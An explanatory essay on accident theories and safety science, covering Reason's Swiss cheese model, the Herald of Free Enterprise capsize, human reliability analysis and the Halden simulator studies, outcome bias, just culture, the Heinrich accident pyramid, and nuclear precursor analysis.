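# Theories of accidents and high-reliability organisations, and how far they apply to AI

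## How did explanations of accidents move from faulty parts to organisations?

Safety science is the study of how accidents happen and how people prevent them. It began with factory inspection, insurance and engineering, and many psychologists and sociologists joined from the late 1970s. Its hardest cases are large accidents in complex technologies such as reactors, chemical plants, ferries and aircraft. Much of the field's disagreement is about where an explanation should stop. An investigator can stop at a broken valve, at the operator who misread the gauge, or at the budget decision that left the operator alone on the shift. Over about sixty years, the usual stopping point moved from faulty parts towards organisational decisions.

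Here, an *accident* is an unintended event that causes serious loss of life, property or function. It may still have been foreseen. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a study of failed engineering projects, describes accidents as "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected)". A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to an accident if conditions turn unfavourable, such as a ship sailing with its doors open. A *barrier*, or defence, is anything that keeps a hazard from doing harm. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook counts training, work rules and certification as defences alongside backup equipment. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an accident but did not.

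Pilots, nurses and control-room operators work at the *sharp end* of a system, in direct contact with its hazards. Those who design, fund, manage and regulate it are at the *blunt end*. *Perspectives on Human Error* credits these terms to the British psychologist James Reason, who also introduced the distinction between active failures and latent conditions. An *active failure* is an error or a breach of rules at the sharp end, usually with immediate effect. A *latent condition* is a weakness that an earlier design or management decision left in the system, harmless until something triggers it.

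### Dominoes, fault trees and control rooms

Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. His name is attached to two ideas: a set of ratios between minor and serious injuries, and a picture of the accident as a row of five falling dominoes. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* lists the dominoes as social environment and ancestry, the fault of the person, the unsafe act or condition, the accident and the injury. Take one domino out and the row stops falling. In practice that meant removing the unsafe act, and so correcting the worker. (The date of the picture is less certain than that of the book: Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues (2017), in *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha*, put the domino metaphor in the early 1940s.)

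After the Second World War, engineers built missiles and reactors with thousands of parts, and they could not wait for accidents to learn which ones mattered. Reliability engineers therefore estimated how often each part would fail and used those estimates to calculate how often the whole system would fail. The *fault tree*, developed at Bell Laboratories in the early 1960s, starts from an unwanted event and works backwards. At each step the analyst asks whether the event requires all of several failures (an AND gate) or only one of them (an OR gate), until the branches end in parts with known failure rates. If a tank overflows only when a valve and an alarm both fail, and each independently fails once in 100 demands, the tank overflows once in 10,000 demands.

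A fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst thought of. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came close to disaster through a combination of faults that, as Swuste and colleagues note, no safety analysis had identified. More than 100 audible alarms rang in the control room, and the operators struggled to tell which mattered. The presidential commission blamed technical failures and human error, but it also found poor training, deficient procedures and an inadequate system of safety management. The operators' trouble with the alarms was poor evidence for the theory that careless workers cause accidents. Researchers in *human factors*, the study of how people and equipment work together, began to treat errors as the result of a bad fit between the two.

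The disasters of the next decade led investigators to look for causes further from the controls. At Bhopal in India in 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant whose refrigeration unit was switched off and whose flare tower was disconnected. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after managers had approved a launch that engineers opposed. Three months later, the operators at Chernobyl ran a test on a reactor with a design flaw that nobody had properly explained to them. Front-line workers made errors in each case, but an investigator who looked only at those errors would have missed most of the causes.

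Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden later divided this history into three ages of safety, which focused in turn on technical measures, human factors and management systems. The division is a useful guide, though the ages overlap a good deal. Heinrich was already writing about people's faults during the technical age, and Swuste and colleagues found that human-error models were still popular in the professional literature of the 1980s. They also found that theory could by then explain disasters after the fact, but could not predict the likelihood or course of future ones.

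### The Swiss cheese model

Reason studied everyday slips before he studied disasters. In the early 1970s, as Larouzee and Le Coze recount in *Good and bad reasons* (2020), he spooned cat food into his teapot while his cat was howling to be fed. He saw that the slip was not random, since he had been doing two similar things side by side, and he began to collect others. The accident reports of the 1980s convinced him that a theory of slips would not explain a disaster like Chernobyl. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he argued that such disasters need many causes at once, "each one necessary but singly insufficient", and that people had committed some of the failures long before there was any sign of an emergency.

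Reason first put the idea in medical terms, writing in 1988 that an organisation carries *resident pathogens*, much as a body carries the makings of heart disease. The more of them it has, the more likely an accident is. Complex systems can hold more pathogens than simple ones, although a simple system with poor defences may be more vulnerable than a complex one. People high in the hierarchy can create more of them than people low down. His most important claim in practice was that safety staff can find pathogens in advance, whereas nobody can predict which operator will slip on which day. He concluded that prevention should concentrate on the pathogens.

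The layers came from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer trained in *defence in depth*, the practice of putting several barriers between a reactor and the public. One evening in 1987, Wreathall drew a set of overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. The version Reason published in 1990 had five planes: senior decision-makers, line management, preconditions such as trained staff and sound equipment, productive work, and defences. In 1993 he added a separate path from management decisions straight to the defences, because he had learned from accidents such as Challenger that a catastrophe can happen without any error by front-line workers. By 1997 he had reduced the picture to hazards, defences and losses, and had replaced "latent failures" with "latent conditions". Wreathall had pressed for the new term, arguing that a decision can create a weakness without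 being a mistake.

The Swiss cheese image was the last addition to Reason's model. Rob Lee, head of the Australian air accident bureau, suggested it in the early 1990s, and Reason used it in a 2000 article for the *British Medical Journal*, whose readers knew little about human factors. Each slice is a barrier and each hole a weakness in it. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from an American health agency, uses surgery on the wrong side of the body as its example. The slices are a convention for marking sides on X-rays, a rule that surgeon and patient sign the site together, and a final check in the operating room. The holes open and close over time, and harm follows only when a hazard passes through a hole in every slice. The article explained the difference between active failures and latent conditions, but the drawing, which is the best-known version of the model, left it out.

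An investigator who uses the model works backwards from the loss. They ask which barriers should have stopped it, why each one failed that day, what made that failure likely, and who made the decision behind it, perhaps years earlier and for good reasons.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the British car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. Water came in over the bow and the ship capsized just outside the harbour. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch, which Britain created as a result, puts the deaths at 193 in *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. The formal investigation by Mr Justice Sheen, which reported that September, had confirmed 188. Sheen's findings are detailed enough to show what failed in each slice, beginning at the sharp end.

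The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin and did not hear the call to stations. The loading officer had to make sure the doors were secure, but he left the car deck before anyone had closed them. Company instructions also required him to be on the bridge before sailing, so he could not easily do both. The bosun was the last man on the deck and saw that the doors were open, but he did not regard closing them as part of his duties.

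The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Under the company's system, nobody reported to him that they were shut, so he assumed all was well if he heard nothing. A warning light would have shown him that they were open. Captains in the fleet had asked for one in 1985, but managers ashore refused, and one joked about whether a light was also needed to show that the man in charge of the doors was awake. The company fitted lights within days of the disaster.

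The ship also had a smaller safety margin than usual because its bow was low in the water. The ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit the ship, so the crew had filled ballast tanks to lower the bow for loading, and the ferry sailed before they could pump the tanks out. As it gathered speed, the bow wave rose above the sill of the open doors. The car deck ran the length of the hull without bulkheads, as was normal on ferries of this type, and water on such a deck runs to one side and capsizes the ship.

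Pressure from shore to leave Zeebrugge early contributed to all this, as did having fewer deck officers than the company used on its Calais route. In a near miss in 1983, a sister ship had sailed from Dover with bow and stern doors open, again because an assistant bosun was asleep, and the company had not changed its system. Sheen criticised the men on board, but he found the "disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company.

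A domino analysis could have stopped at the sleeping man. An investigator using Reason's scheme would go on to examine the timetable and the refused request, both of which a company can change before the next sailing. But the scheme fits the accident only loosely. There was no warning light, so it can't be counted as a barrier with a hole in it. Ballast is not a barrier, and the timetable affected several slices at once.

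### What the critics object to

The main criticisms of the model concern these gaps. Several critics, including the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, find it too vague to use because the drawing gives no rule for deciding what counts as a slice or a hole in a real organisation, and does not show how decisions at the top produce failures at the bottom. Two investigators of the *Herald* could draw different slices, and the model would offer no way to decide which of them was right.

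Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that the picture assumes the barriers are independent. Suppose that three barriers each fail on one voyage in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together on one voyage in a million. But if a shared cause, such as a rushed departure, also disables all three on one voyage in 1,000, which engineers call common-cause failure, the rate of joint failure rises to roughly one in 1,000. An owner who multiplied the three figures would underestimate that rate by a factor of about 1,000. Reason's 1993 drawing could show a shared cause, through the path from management straight to the defences, but the slices in the 2000 drawing do not.

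The third complaint is about the arrow through the holes. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist, classes the model as "complex linear" because it has more causes than a row of dominoes, but they still combine along a line, without feedback between them. Leveson goes further and regards it as Heinrich's dominoes under another name. Safeguard's *pure reason*, an essay on Reason's work, makes the related criticism that the picture is static and shows little of how defences wear away. Reason did once draw a mouse nibbling at one of the layers, which acknowledges that defences wear away but doesn't explain what causes it.

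Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason. They point out that the critics attack only the simplified drawing of 2000 and ignore earlier versions, and that Leveson is wrong to say the model makes an operator's unsafe act the final event, since its arrow ends in the accident. They also suspect that some of the criticism is commercially motivated, because proponents of rival models compete for consulting work. That may be so, but Reason and Wreathall ran a consultancy too, and a critic's motive does not affect whether barriers are independent.

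In his own reply in 2006, Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never intended it as a scientific model of that kind. He cared more about its use as a picture that engineers, managers and regulators could share. Even this modest claim has some evidence against it. Thomas Perneger, in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), showed the diagram without its labels to health professionals who said they were comfortable with it. Most knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure. Only about half read the arrow as a path towards an accident, 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes, and few thought of adding a barrier as a way to improve safety. The picture reliably conveys little more than that several things went wrong, though that was worth conveying in 1990.

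By 1997 Reason was also worried that his ideas had succeeded too well, and that investigators had gone too far in looking for causes remote from the event in time and place. The worry is serious because an inquiry that digs long enough will find latent conditions in almost any organisation, including those that have had no accident. Finding them after an accident therefore does not show that they caused it. An investigator would also have to know how common the same weaknesses are in organisations that have not had accidents.

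### The theories that followed

Later theorists tried to explain what the Swiss cheese model leaves out, especially how weaknesses interact and build up. Some of their accounts can be used together. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, examined a single offshore gas blow-out from six perspectives in turn because it held that investigators need more than one.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues that some accidents are inevitable, however good the management, in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can quickly understand and where disturbances spread before anyone can step in. Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that certain air traffic control centres, aircraft carriers and power plants run such systems with very few serious failures, and they study the habits that make this possible. Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, describes the normalization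 of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from expected performance because nothing bad has followed so far. In theories of drift, which go back to the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, cost and workload pressures move everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation in small steps that each look reasonable. Hollnagel and others in resilience engineering see safety as the ability to adjust when events exceed the plan. They study how work usually goes right, an approach Hollnagel calls Safety-II. In Leveson's model, STAMP, safety is a problem of control, so an accident can happen even when every part works as designed if nobody has kept the system as a whole within safe limits.

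## Is human error a cause of accidents, and can it be counted?

Researchers agree that people made errors on the *Herald* and at Three Mile Island, but disagree about how much those errors explain. Reliability engineers treat an error much like a valve failure, as an event they can classify and give a probability. Critics such as Dekker and Hollnagel reply that "error" is a judgement people make once they know something went wrong. Experiments bear on both positions. Some compare predictions of error with what trained crews do, and others measure how much knowing the outcome changes people's opinion of a decision.

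### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The usual classification goes back to Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts that he had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits. He wanted to know how skilled people do such work, including when it goes well. His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols* (1983) distinguishes three levels of behaviour. *Skill-based* behaviour runs without conscious control, as when a driver keeps a car in its lane. In *rule-based* behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a known procedure. In *knowledge-based* behaviour, the situation is unfamiliar, and the person has to set a goal, devise a plan and see whether it works.

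An operator can use the same gauge at all three levels. The reading is a *signal* when the operator turns a valve to hold the needle steady, a *sign* when a reading below a certain mark means "start the pump", and a *symbol* when the operator reasons from it about what may be leaking. So an operator can read a gauge correctly and still make a mistake by applying a familiar rule to a situation that needed thought.

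Reason built his own scheme on these levels. In a *slip*, the plan is right but the action is wrong, as with the cat food in the teapot. A *lapse* is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. In a *mistake*, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong, because the person either applied the wrong rule or reasoned from incomplete knowledge. A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without any wish to cause harm. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A better control layout may prevent slips, but it won't stop people from breaking a rule when they can't finish the job otherwise.

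The captain of the *Herald* made a rule-based mistake when he assumed the doors were closed because no one had told him otherwise. The loading officer left the car deck early, which was closer to a violation, though his instructions conflicted. Reason's categories describe how thought and action go wrong, so they are of little use in classifying the assistant bosun, who was asleep.

### Do coders agree?

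The *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed from Reason's model, is one way to count which kinds of error are common across a large set of accident reports. A coder assigns each causal factor to one of 19 categories, which are grouped into four levels: unsafe acts, their preconditions, supervision and the organisation. The counts are useful only if two coders would put the same factor in the same category.

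The evidence on whether accident causes can be classified reliably is mixed. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 safety professionals to classify 95 causal factors from real industrial accidents, and concluded that the system is reliable. However, Shappell and Wiegmann were co-authors, and the participants had just finished a two-day training course. Ergai and colleagues also gave them the causal factors, which an investigator would first have to pick out of a messy report.

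Raters agreed less in conditions closer to ordinary use. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* tested the system in a small military air traffic control organisation and found low agreement on the categories among both controllers and human factors specialists. Raters who applied the US Department of Defense's more detailed version to two aviation mishaps agreed reasonably well on most of the codes that did not apply, but not on those that at least half of them thought did. With a long list of codes, it is easy to agree on what is absent, but a manager who wants to know what to fix needs raters to agree on what is present. HFACS can organise an investigation, but a small change in its totals between years may only mean that a different person did the coding.

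### Putting a probability on error

Human reliability analysis tries to predict how often people will fail at a task. Simon French, a critic of its methods, traces it to the 1960s, when analysts treated a person like any other component and followed the consequences of the person's failure through a fault tree. According to *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, the methods still share two principles: any task has some chance of failure even under the best conditions, and worse conditions increase that chance.

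The best-known early method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain developed for nuclear plants at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Its steps, set out in *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), take a lot of skilled labour. The analyst divides a task into small elements, looks up a basic error probability for each and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. They then allow for the effect of one error on the next, and add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure.

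HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. Jerry Williams proposed it in 1985 with nine general types of task and 38 *error-producing conditions*, each of which has a maximum multiplier. Suppose an operator has to return a system to its normal state by following a procedure, with some checking. The basic error probability for that type of task is 0.003. A shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11, and inexperience by up to 3. The analyst judges how fully each condition applies, say 0.4 for time and 0.5 for inexperience, and calculates:

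- Time shortage: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- Inexperience: (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2
- Error probability: 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03

Subtracting 1 and adding it back means a condition that does not apply at all multiplies the probability by 1, leaving it unchanged. The operator in the example is likely to fail about three times in 100, ten times as often as under good conditions.

Some research supports the multipliers. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) reviewed about 25,000 papers and abstracts, found 180 that met their standards, and kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged. Williams invented the method, so he was checking his own figures, and he and Bell kept a multiplier if they found new support for it or nothing against it. They kept the one for conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, for example, although by their own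 account nobody had researched that condition systematically.

The proportions are a bigger problem, because they come from the analyst's judgement. An analyst who put the time shortage at 0.1 instead of 0.4 would get a probability of 0.012, and one who put it at 0.8 would get 0.054.

### The Halden experiments

To test such predictions, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported an international comparison at a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) covers 14 crews of licensed operators and 13 teams of analysts. The teams applied 14 analyses to 15 possible failures. The crews dealt with two emergencies, a ruptured tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, each in a simple and a complicated version. The crews did not know in advance what would happen, and the staff who analysed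 their performance had not seen the predictions.

In the complicated version of the ruptured-tube scenario, the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak had failed. Seven of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the damaged steam generator as the test required. One team of analysts had put the probability of that failure at 0.02. Another team had predicted a failure probability of 0.025 for an even harder task, which every crew failed. Both teams had assumed that the crews would have nothing left to diagnose once they opened the right procedure.

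For the ruptured tube, the estimates for a single failure typically differed by about a factor of 100, even after the researchers removed the highest and lowest. For the loss of water, they differed by closer to a factor of ten. Many methods underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks, though no method's estimates were consistently too high or too low. A regulator therefore cannot assume that any one method's figures are a cautious upper limit, although the NRC says this assumption is common.

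There were too few crews to test the small probabilities. If 14 crews attempt a task and none fails, the true failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.01% and 13%, a range consistent with almost any prediction for an easy task.

With one exception, only one team applied each method at Halden, so nobody could tell whether the method or the analysts were responsible for a bad estimate. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports a smaller follow-up at an American plant, with four crews and nine teams of analysts. Two teams applied each of the main methods. For most tasks, estimates from teams using the same method were within about a factor of ten of each other. The differences came largely from choices that the methods left open, such as how to divide up a task or how much time to assume for it. Most teams still ranked the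 tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty.

A ranking is useful to a plant that has to decide which procedure to rewrite first. But a fault tree needs absolute figures, which are much less reliable. For example, a tank might overflow only if a valve fails, which happens once in 100 demands, and an operator then misses the alarm. If estimates of the probability that the operator misses it range from 0.003 to 0.3, the predicted rate of overflow ranges from three in 100,000 demands to three in 1,000. Many designs would look acceptable at the low end of that range but not at the high end.

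### Judging after the fact

Investigators have the opposite difficulty, because they know what happened. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that such knowledge is hard to set aside. He described events to people and asked them how likely various outcomes were. He told some of them the outcome and asked what people who did not know it would say. Their estimates for that outcome were higher than those of people who had not been told. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as more predictable than it was.

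*Outcome bias* is a separate effect, in which people think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the risk was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart bypass that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, students rated the decision higher when it succeeded 44% of the time, higher when it failed 9% of the time, and the same otherwise. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had repeated an earlier answer, so the experiment may have understated the effect.

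Professionals also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or the reverse. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent.

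The size of the effect depends on the question. When researchers varied the patient's outcome in malpractice cases and asked American doctors whether the patient should have seen a specialist, their answers hardly changed. Baron and Hershey also point out that it is sometimes reasonable to learn from an outcome, because people judging a decision often do not know what the decision-maker knew, and a bad result is then some evidence of a bad decision. But the anaesthetists had the same facts about the care in both versions.

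### Where an investigator stops

Investigators in hospitals and industry commonly use *root-cause analysis* to look for causes beyond the person directly involved in the accident. They ask why the event happened, then why that was so, and continue until they reach an underlying cause, but it is hard to decide when they have reached one.

The loss-of-water test at Halden is a good example because the researchers recorded the circumstances in detail. In the complicated version, crews had to start an emergency cooling method before the steam generators boiled dry. The procedure was to start when the level in two of the three generators fell below 12%, but two of the level gauges had failed and never showed a level that low. Seven of the ten crews whose runs the researchers could analyse did not start in time.

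An investigator could say that the operators failed to watch the levels carefully, that the gauges failed, that the procedure did not allow for failed gauges, or that the crews practised this emergency once every six years and never with faulty level readings. Each explanation is true and suggests a different repair, but the facts do not establish any one of them as the root cause. Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar explanation for which they know a cure. This is a sensible way to choose a repair, as long as nobody assumes that the explanation they stopped at is the root cause.

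The investigator's theory also affects the answer. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals in 2009 and summed up the problem as "what you look for is what you find". Someone who codes an accident with HFACS will look for failures of supervision because the scheme has a level for them, and may miss a cause that has no category. Leveson designed CAST, her own method of accident analysis, partly to avoid the search for a single root cause, but it also guides what investigators look for.

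Unlike a real accident, the simulator allows a comparison between crews in the same situation. Seven out of ten failed, so replacing one crew with another would usually have made no difference. Of the three that started in time, two did so for the wrong reason, after letting the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rise too high. In the third, one operator watched the levels closely and realised that the gauges were wrong. Error was therefore a cause in the ordinary sense, since better monitoring could have prevented the failure. But a plant can repair a procedure more easily than it can find ten operators like that one, so error was a poor target for prevention.

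### Accountability and just culture

If situations explain so much, it may seem unfair to hold anyone responsible. Expecting punishment also leads people to hide their errors, so the organisation loses the information it needs to prevent the next one.

There is still a good case for keeping some individual accountability. A few people knowingly take serious risks, and colleagues who follow the rules have reason to resent it if the risk-takers face no consequences. It is also hard to limit the argument that circumstances excuse people. If time pressure excuses the operator, then budget pressure excuses the manager who set the timetable, and so on until nobody is responsible.

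A *just culture* is the usual compromise. Reason described it as a culture in which people can report errors without fear but know that some conduct is unacceptable. In a widely used version by the American engineer and lawyer David Marx, managers console someone who made an honest error, coach someone who took a shortcut without seeing the danger, and punish someone who consciously disregarded a serious risk. Reason also recommended a *substitution test*, which involves judging whether another person with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. The Halden experiments come close to carrying out that test in practice, and most of the crews would have passed it.

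A company normally has to imagine what the substitute would have done, and it does so after the accident, when hindsight makes the danger look obvious. Dekker argues that who has the power to draw the line between honest error and recklessness therefore matters more than where they draw it. For example, a manager who approved the timetable is in a poor position to judge whether the officer who hurried was reckless.

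Outcome bias is another difficulty, but it can be partly remedied. PSNet notes that radiologists read a chest X-ray differently once they know what happened to the patient, and it advises hospitals to withhold the outcome from an independent panel that reviews the care. Withholding the outcome is impossible after a ferry has capsized, but it is practical in the much larger number of cases where someone broke a rule and little or nothing came of it.

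## Do minor accidents and near misses predict disasters?

Heinrich, who drew the row of dominoes, also gave managers a reason to study accidents without serious injuries. He estimated that for every accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Frank Bird, who also worked in American insurance, published a longer version in 1969, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 accidents with no injury or damage for every serious injury. Safety managers usually draw these figures as a triangle or pyramid, with serious injuries at the top.

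People have based three claims on the pyramid. One is that the ratio is fixed, so that halving minor accidents would halve major ones. Another is that minor and major accidents have the same causes. The most modest is that a site with many minor accidents is more likely to have a major one later. This last claim could be true even if the other two were false, since a badly run site may have more accidents of every kind.

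### The ratio

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures. The safety consultant Fred Manuele searched for the original files but could not find them (*Reviewing Heinrich*, 2011). Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, said he had only the earlier editions to work from.

Those editions differ on what Heinrich counted. In the first, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second they were "similar", and in the third they also involved the same person, but Heinrich never explained the changes. In 1959 he gave his source as a study of more than 5,000 cases. By his own ratio, over 4,500 of these would have been accidents without injury, which companies rarely recorded. Manuele doubts that the database existed. Rebbitt (2014) points out in *Pyramid Power* that without the database, nobody can completely refute the figures either.

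Heinrich counted any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation office as a "major injury", and he said that most of these were not even fractures. The pyramid with a death at the top therefore came later.

Other data give very different ratios. In British figures that Rebbitt reproduces, there were 48 accidents without injury for each reportable injury in food manufacturing, 126 in oil production and 3,569 in construction. The ratio also depends on the hazard. Manuele gives the example of a builder who steps back into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor and clearly does not have ten chances in 11 of walking away. The ratio can change over time too. Between 1999 and 2003, American insurance claims below $2,000 fell about five times as much as claims above $50,000. A manager who halves minor injuries therefore can't assume that deaths will also halve.

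### Shared causes

The evidence is mixed on whether more and less severe events have the same causes. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* (Salminen, Saari and colleagues, 1992) compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and found that the two groups differed in both type and contributing factors. But a study of British railways found that near misses and accidents had similar causes.

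American mines provide much more data. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at the US government's institute for workplace safety (NIOSH), lists the ten most common causes of each type of event from 2000 to 2012. The table shows five of these causes, with a dash where a cause was not in the top ten.

| Cause | Near misses | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Permanent disabilities | Deaths |
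|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof fall | 73% | 3% | 2% | 9% |
| Powered haulage | 0.4% | 10% | 15% | 29% |
| Machinery | – | 11% | 24% | 19% |
| Handling material | – | 34% | 46% | – |
| Slip or fall | – | 25% | 3% | 10% |

Handling material accounted for nearly half of the permanent disabilities but hardly any deaths. Better gloves might therefore greatly improve a mine's injury record but do little to prevent a truck from crushing someone. Machinery, however, caused many disabilities and many deaths, so some causes are shared. Manuele rejects the pyramid but accepts that frequent accidents may be a warning of severe ones when they involve a powerful source of energy, such as a vehicle or an electrical supply.

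### Forecasting deaths in mines

In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) had already used the same records to test whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there the next. They followed 27,446 mines and found 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year, or roughly three for every 1,000 years of mine operation.

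After allowing for hours worked and for the other types of incident, Yorio and Moore found that each additional permanently disabling injury at a mine multiplied the odds of a death in the following year by 1.37, and each additional near miss multiplied them by 1.02. Without these adjustments the multipliers were 6.6 and 1.08, but a mine with more workers has more accidents of every kind. Less serious injuries, whether or not they led to lost days, had a detectable effect only before the adjustments.

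The results looked more like a pyramid when Yorio and Moore grouped mines by total days lost or restricted. After adjusting for hours worked, mines with more than 100 such days had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that had none. But Yorio and Moore chose the boundaries between groups after trying several, which can make a pattern look stronger than it is. The absolute risk also stays small. If a mine with no such days had a 0.3% chance of a death the next year, the same mine with more than 100 would have about a 0.8% chance.

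The near misses in these records came from a specific list of dangerous events that American mines have to report, including fires, explosions and failures of hoisting equipment. About three-quarters were falls of rock that could easily have killed someone. The study is therefore better evidence for counting dangerous events than for counting cuts and bruises.

Moore and colleagues argue that reducing near misses and minor injuries should reduce deaths even if their causes differ, perhaps because the effort improves the whole organisation's approach to safety. That may happen, but the study does not show it, because the researchers observed the mines without testing any change in them. Moore and colleagues also expect mines to under-report minor events, and a mine that hides its near misses will look safer than one that records them.

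In construction, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR*, found no association between deaths and the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), using 15 years of monthly figures from ten companies. TRIR is the number of work injuries that need more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Hallowell and colleagues also estimated that 96% to 98% of the variation in the rate was random. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a recorded rate of 1, but its underlying rate could plausibly be between 0.18 and 5.66.

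The finding about deaths is less well supported than the point about small numbers. Hallowell and colleagues do not say how many deaths there were, and their total of 3.26 trillion working hours cannot be right, because the companies would have needed an average of about 11 million full-time workers each. If they meant billions, the average would be about 11,000, which is more believable.

### Texas City

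On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a processing unit when flammable liquid overfilled a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to collect released liquid. The liquid shot out like a geyser and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. Johnson's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* reports that the explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180. Bill Hoyle, a former investigations manager at the US Chemical Safety Board, told Johnson that the refinery had had a very low rate of recordable injuries.

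The board and an independent panel under the former Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had emphasised personal safety and neglected process safety. *Personal safety* means protecting individual workers from hazards such as falls, cuts and vehicles. *Process safety* means keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment. Personal accidents usually hurt one person, but they are fairly common, so they dominate an injury rate. A large release of fuel is rare but can kill many people at once. Handrails and safety boots will lower the injury rate, but they won't prevent a release caused by a faulty level gauge.

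Refiners kept using injury rates as evidence of safety after the explosion. An industry representative pointed out that refineries had 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2008, compared with 5 in all manufacturing. A trade association gave Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, its Gold Award for safety performance in 2006 and 2007, and in April 2010 a fire there killed seven workers. The two refineries show that a low injury rate is poor evidence that a plant has its process hazards under control. They do not prove that injury rates are useless everywhere, since low rates were normal in the industry.

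Texas City also had more relevant near misses. The Chemical Safety Board found eight earlier serious releases from the same blowdown system, and high liquid levels during most previous start-ups of the tower that overfilled. BP had not replaced the blowdown drum with a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. Counting these events separately from falls and cuts would have given managers a better measure of the danger.

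### Precursors in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators go further and estimate how close each event came to damaging the reactor core. A near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows why this is useful. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the problem in time. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with a reactor near full power, and its core partly melted.

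The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. A *precursor* is an event or fault that would have led to core damage if certain other things had also gone wrong. Analysts take a fault-tree model of the plant, set the probability of whatever failed to 1, and leave the other probabilities at their usual values.

Suppose that a plant loses its normal cooling supply once in ten years. It then depends on two backup pumps, each of which fails once in 100 demands, and on a last-resort measure that fails once in ten. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of core damage is:

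- 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001, or one in a million

One day the normal supply fails, and so does one of the pumps, but the other pump works. The chance of core damage given those two failures was:

- 1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

The analyst keeps the second pump's chance of failure above zero even though it worked that day, because setting it to zero would make every near miss appear risk-free.

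If the event is a hidden fault, the analyst calculates how much it raised the risk while it lasted. In this example, one broken pump that nobody noticed for a year would raise the yearly probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. The NRC counts an event or fault as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

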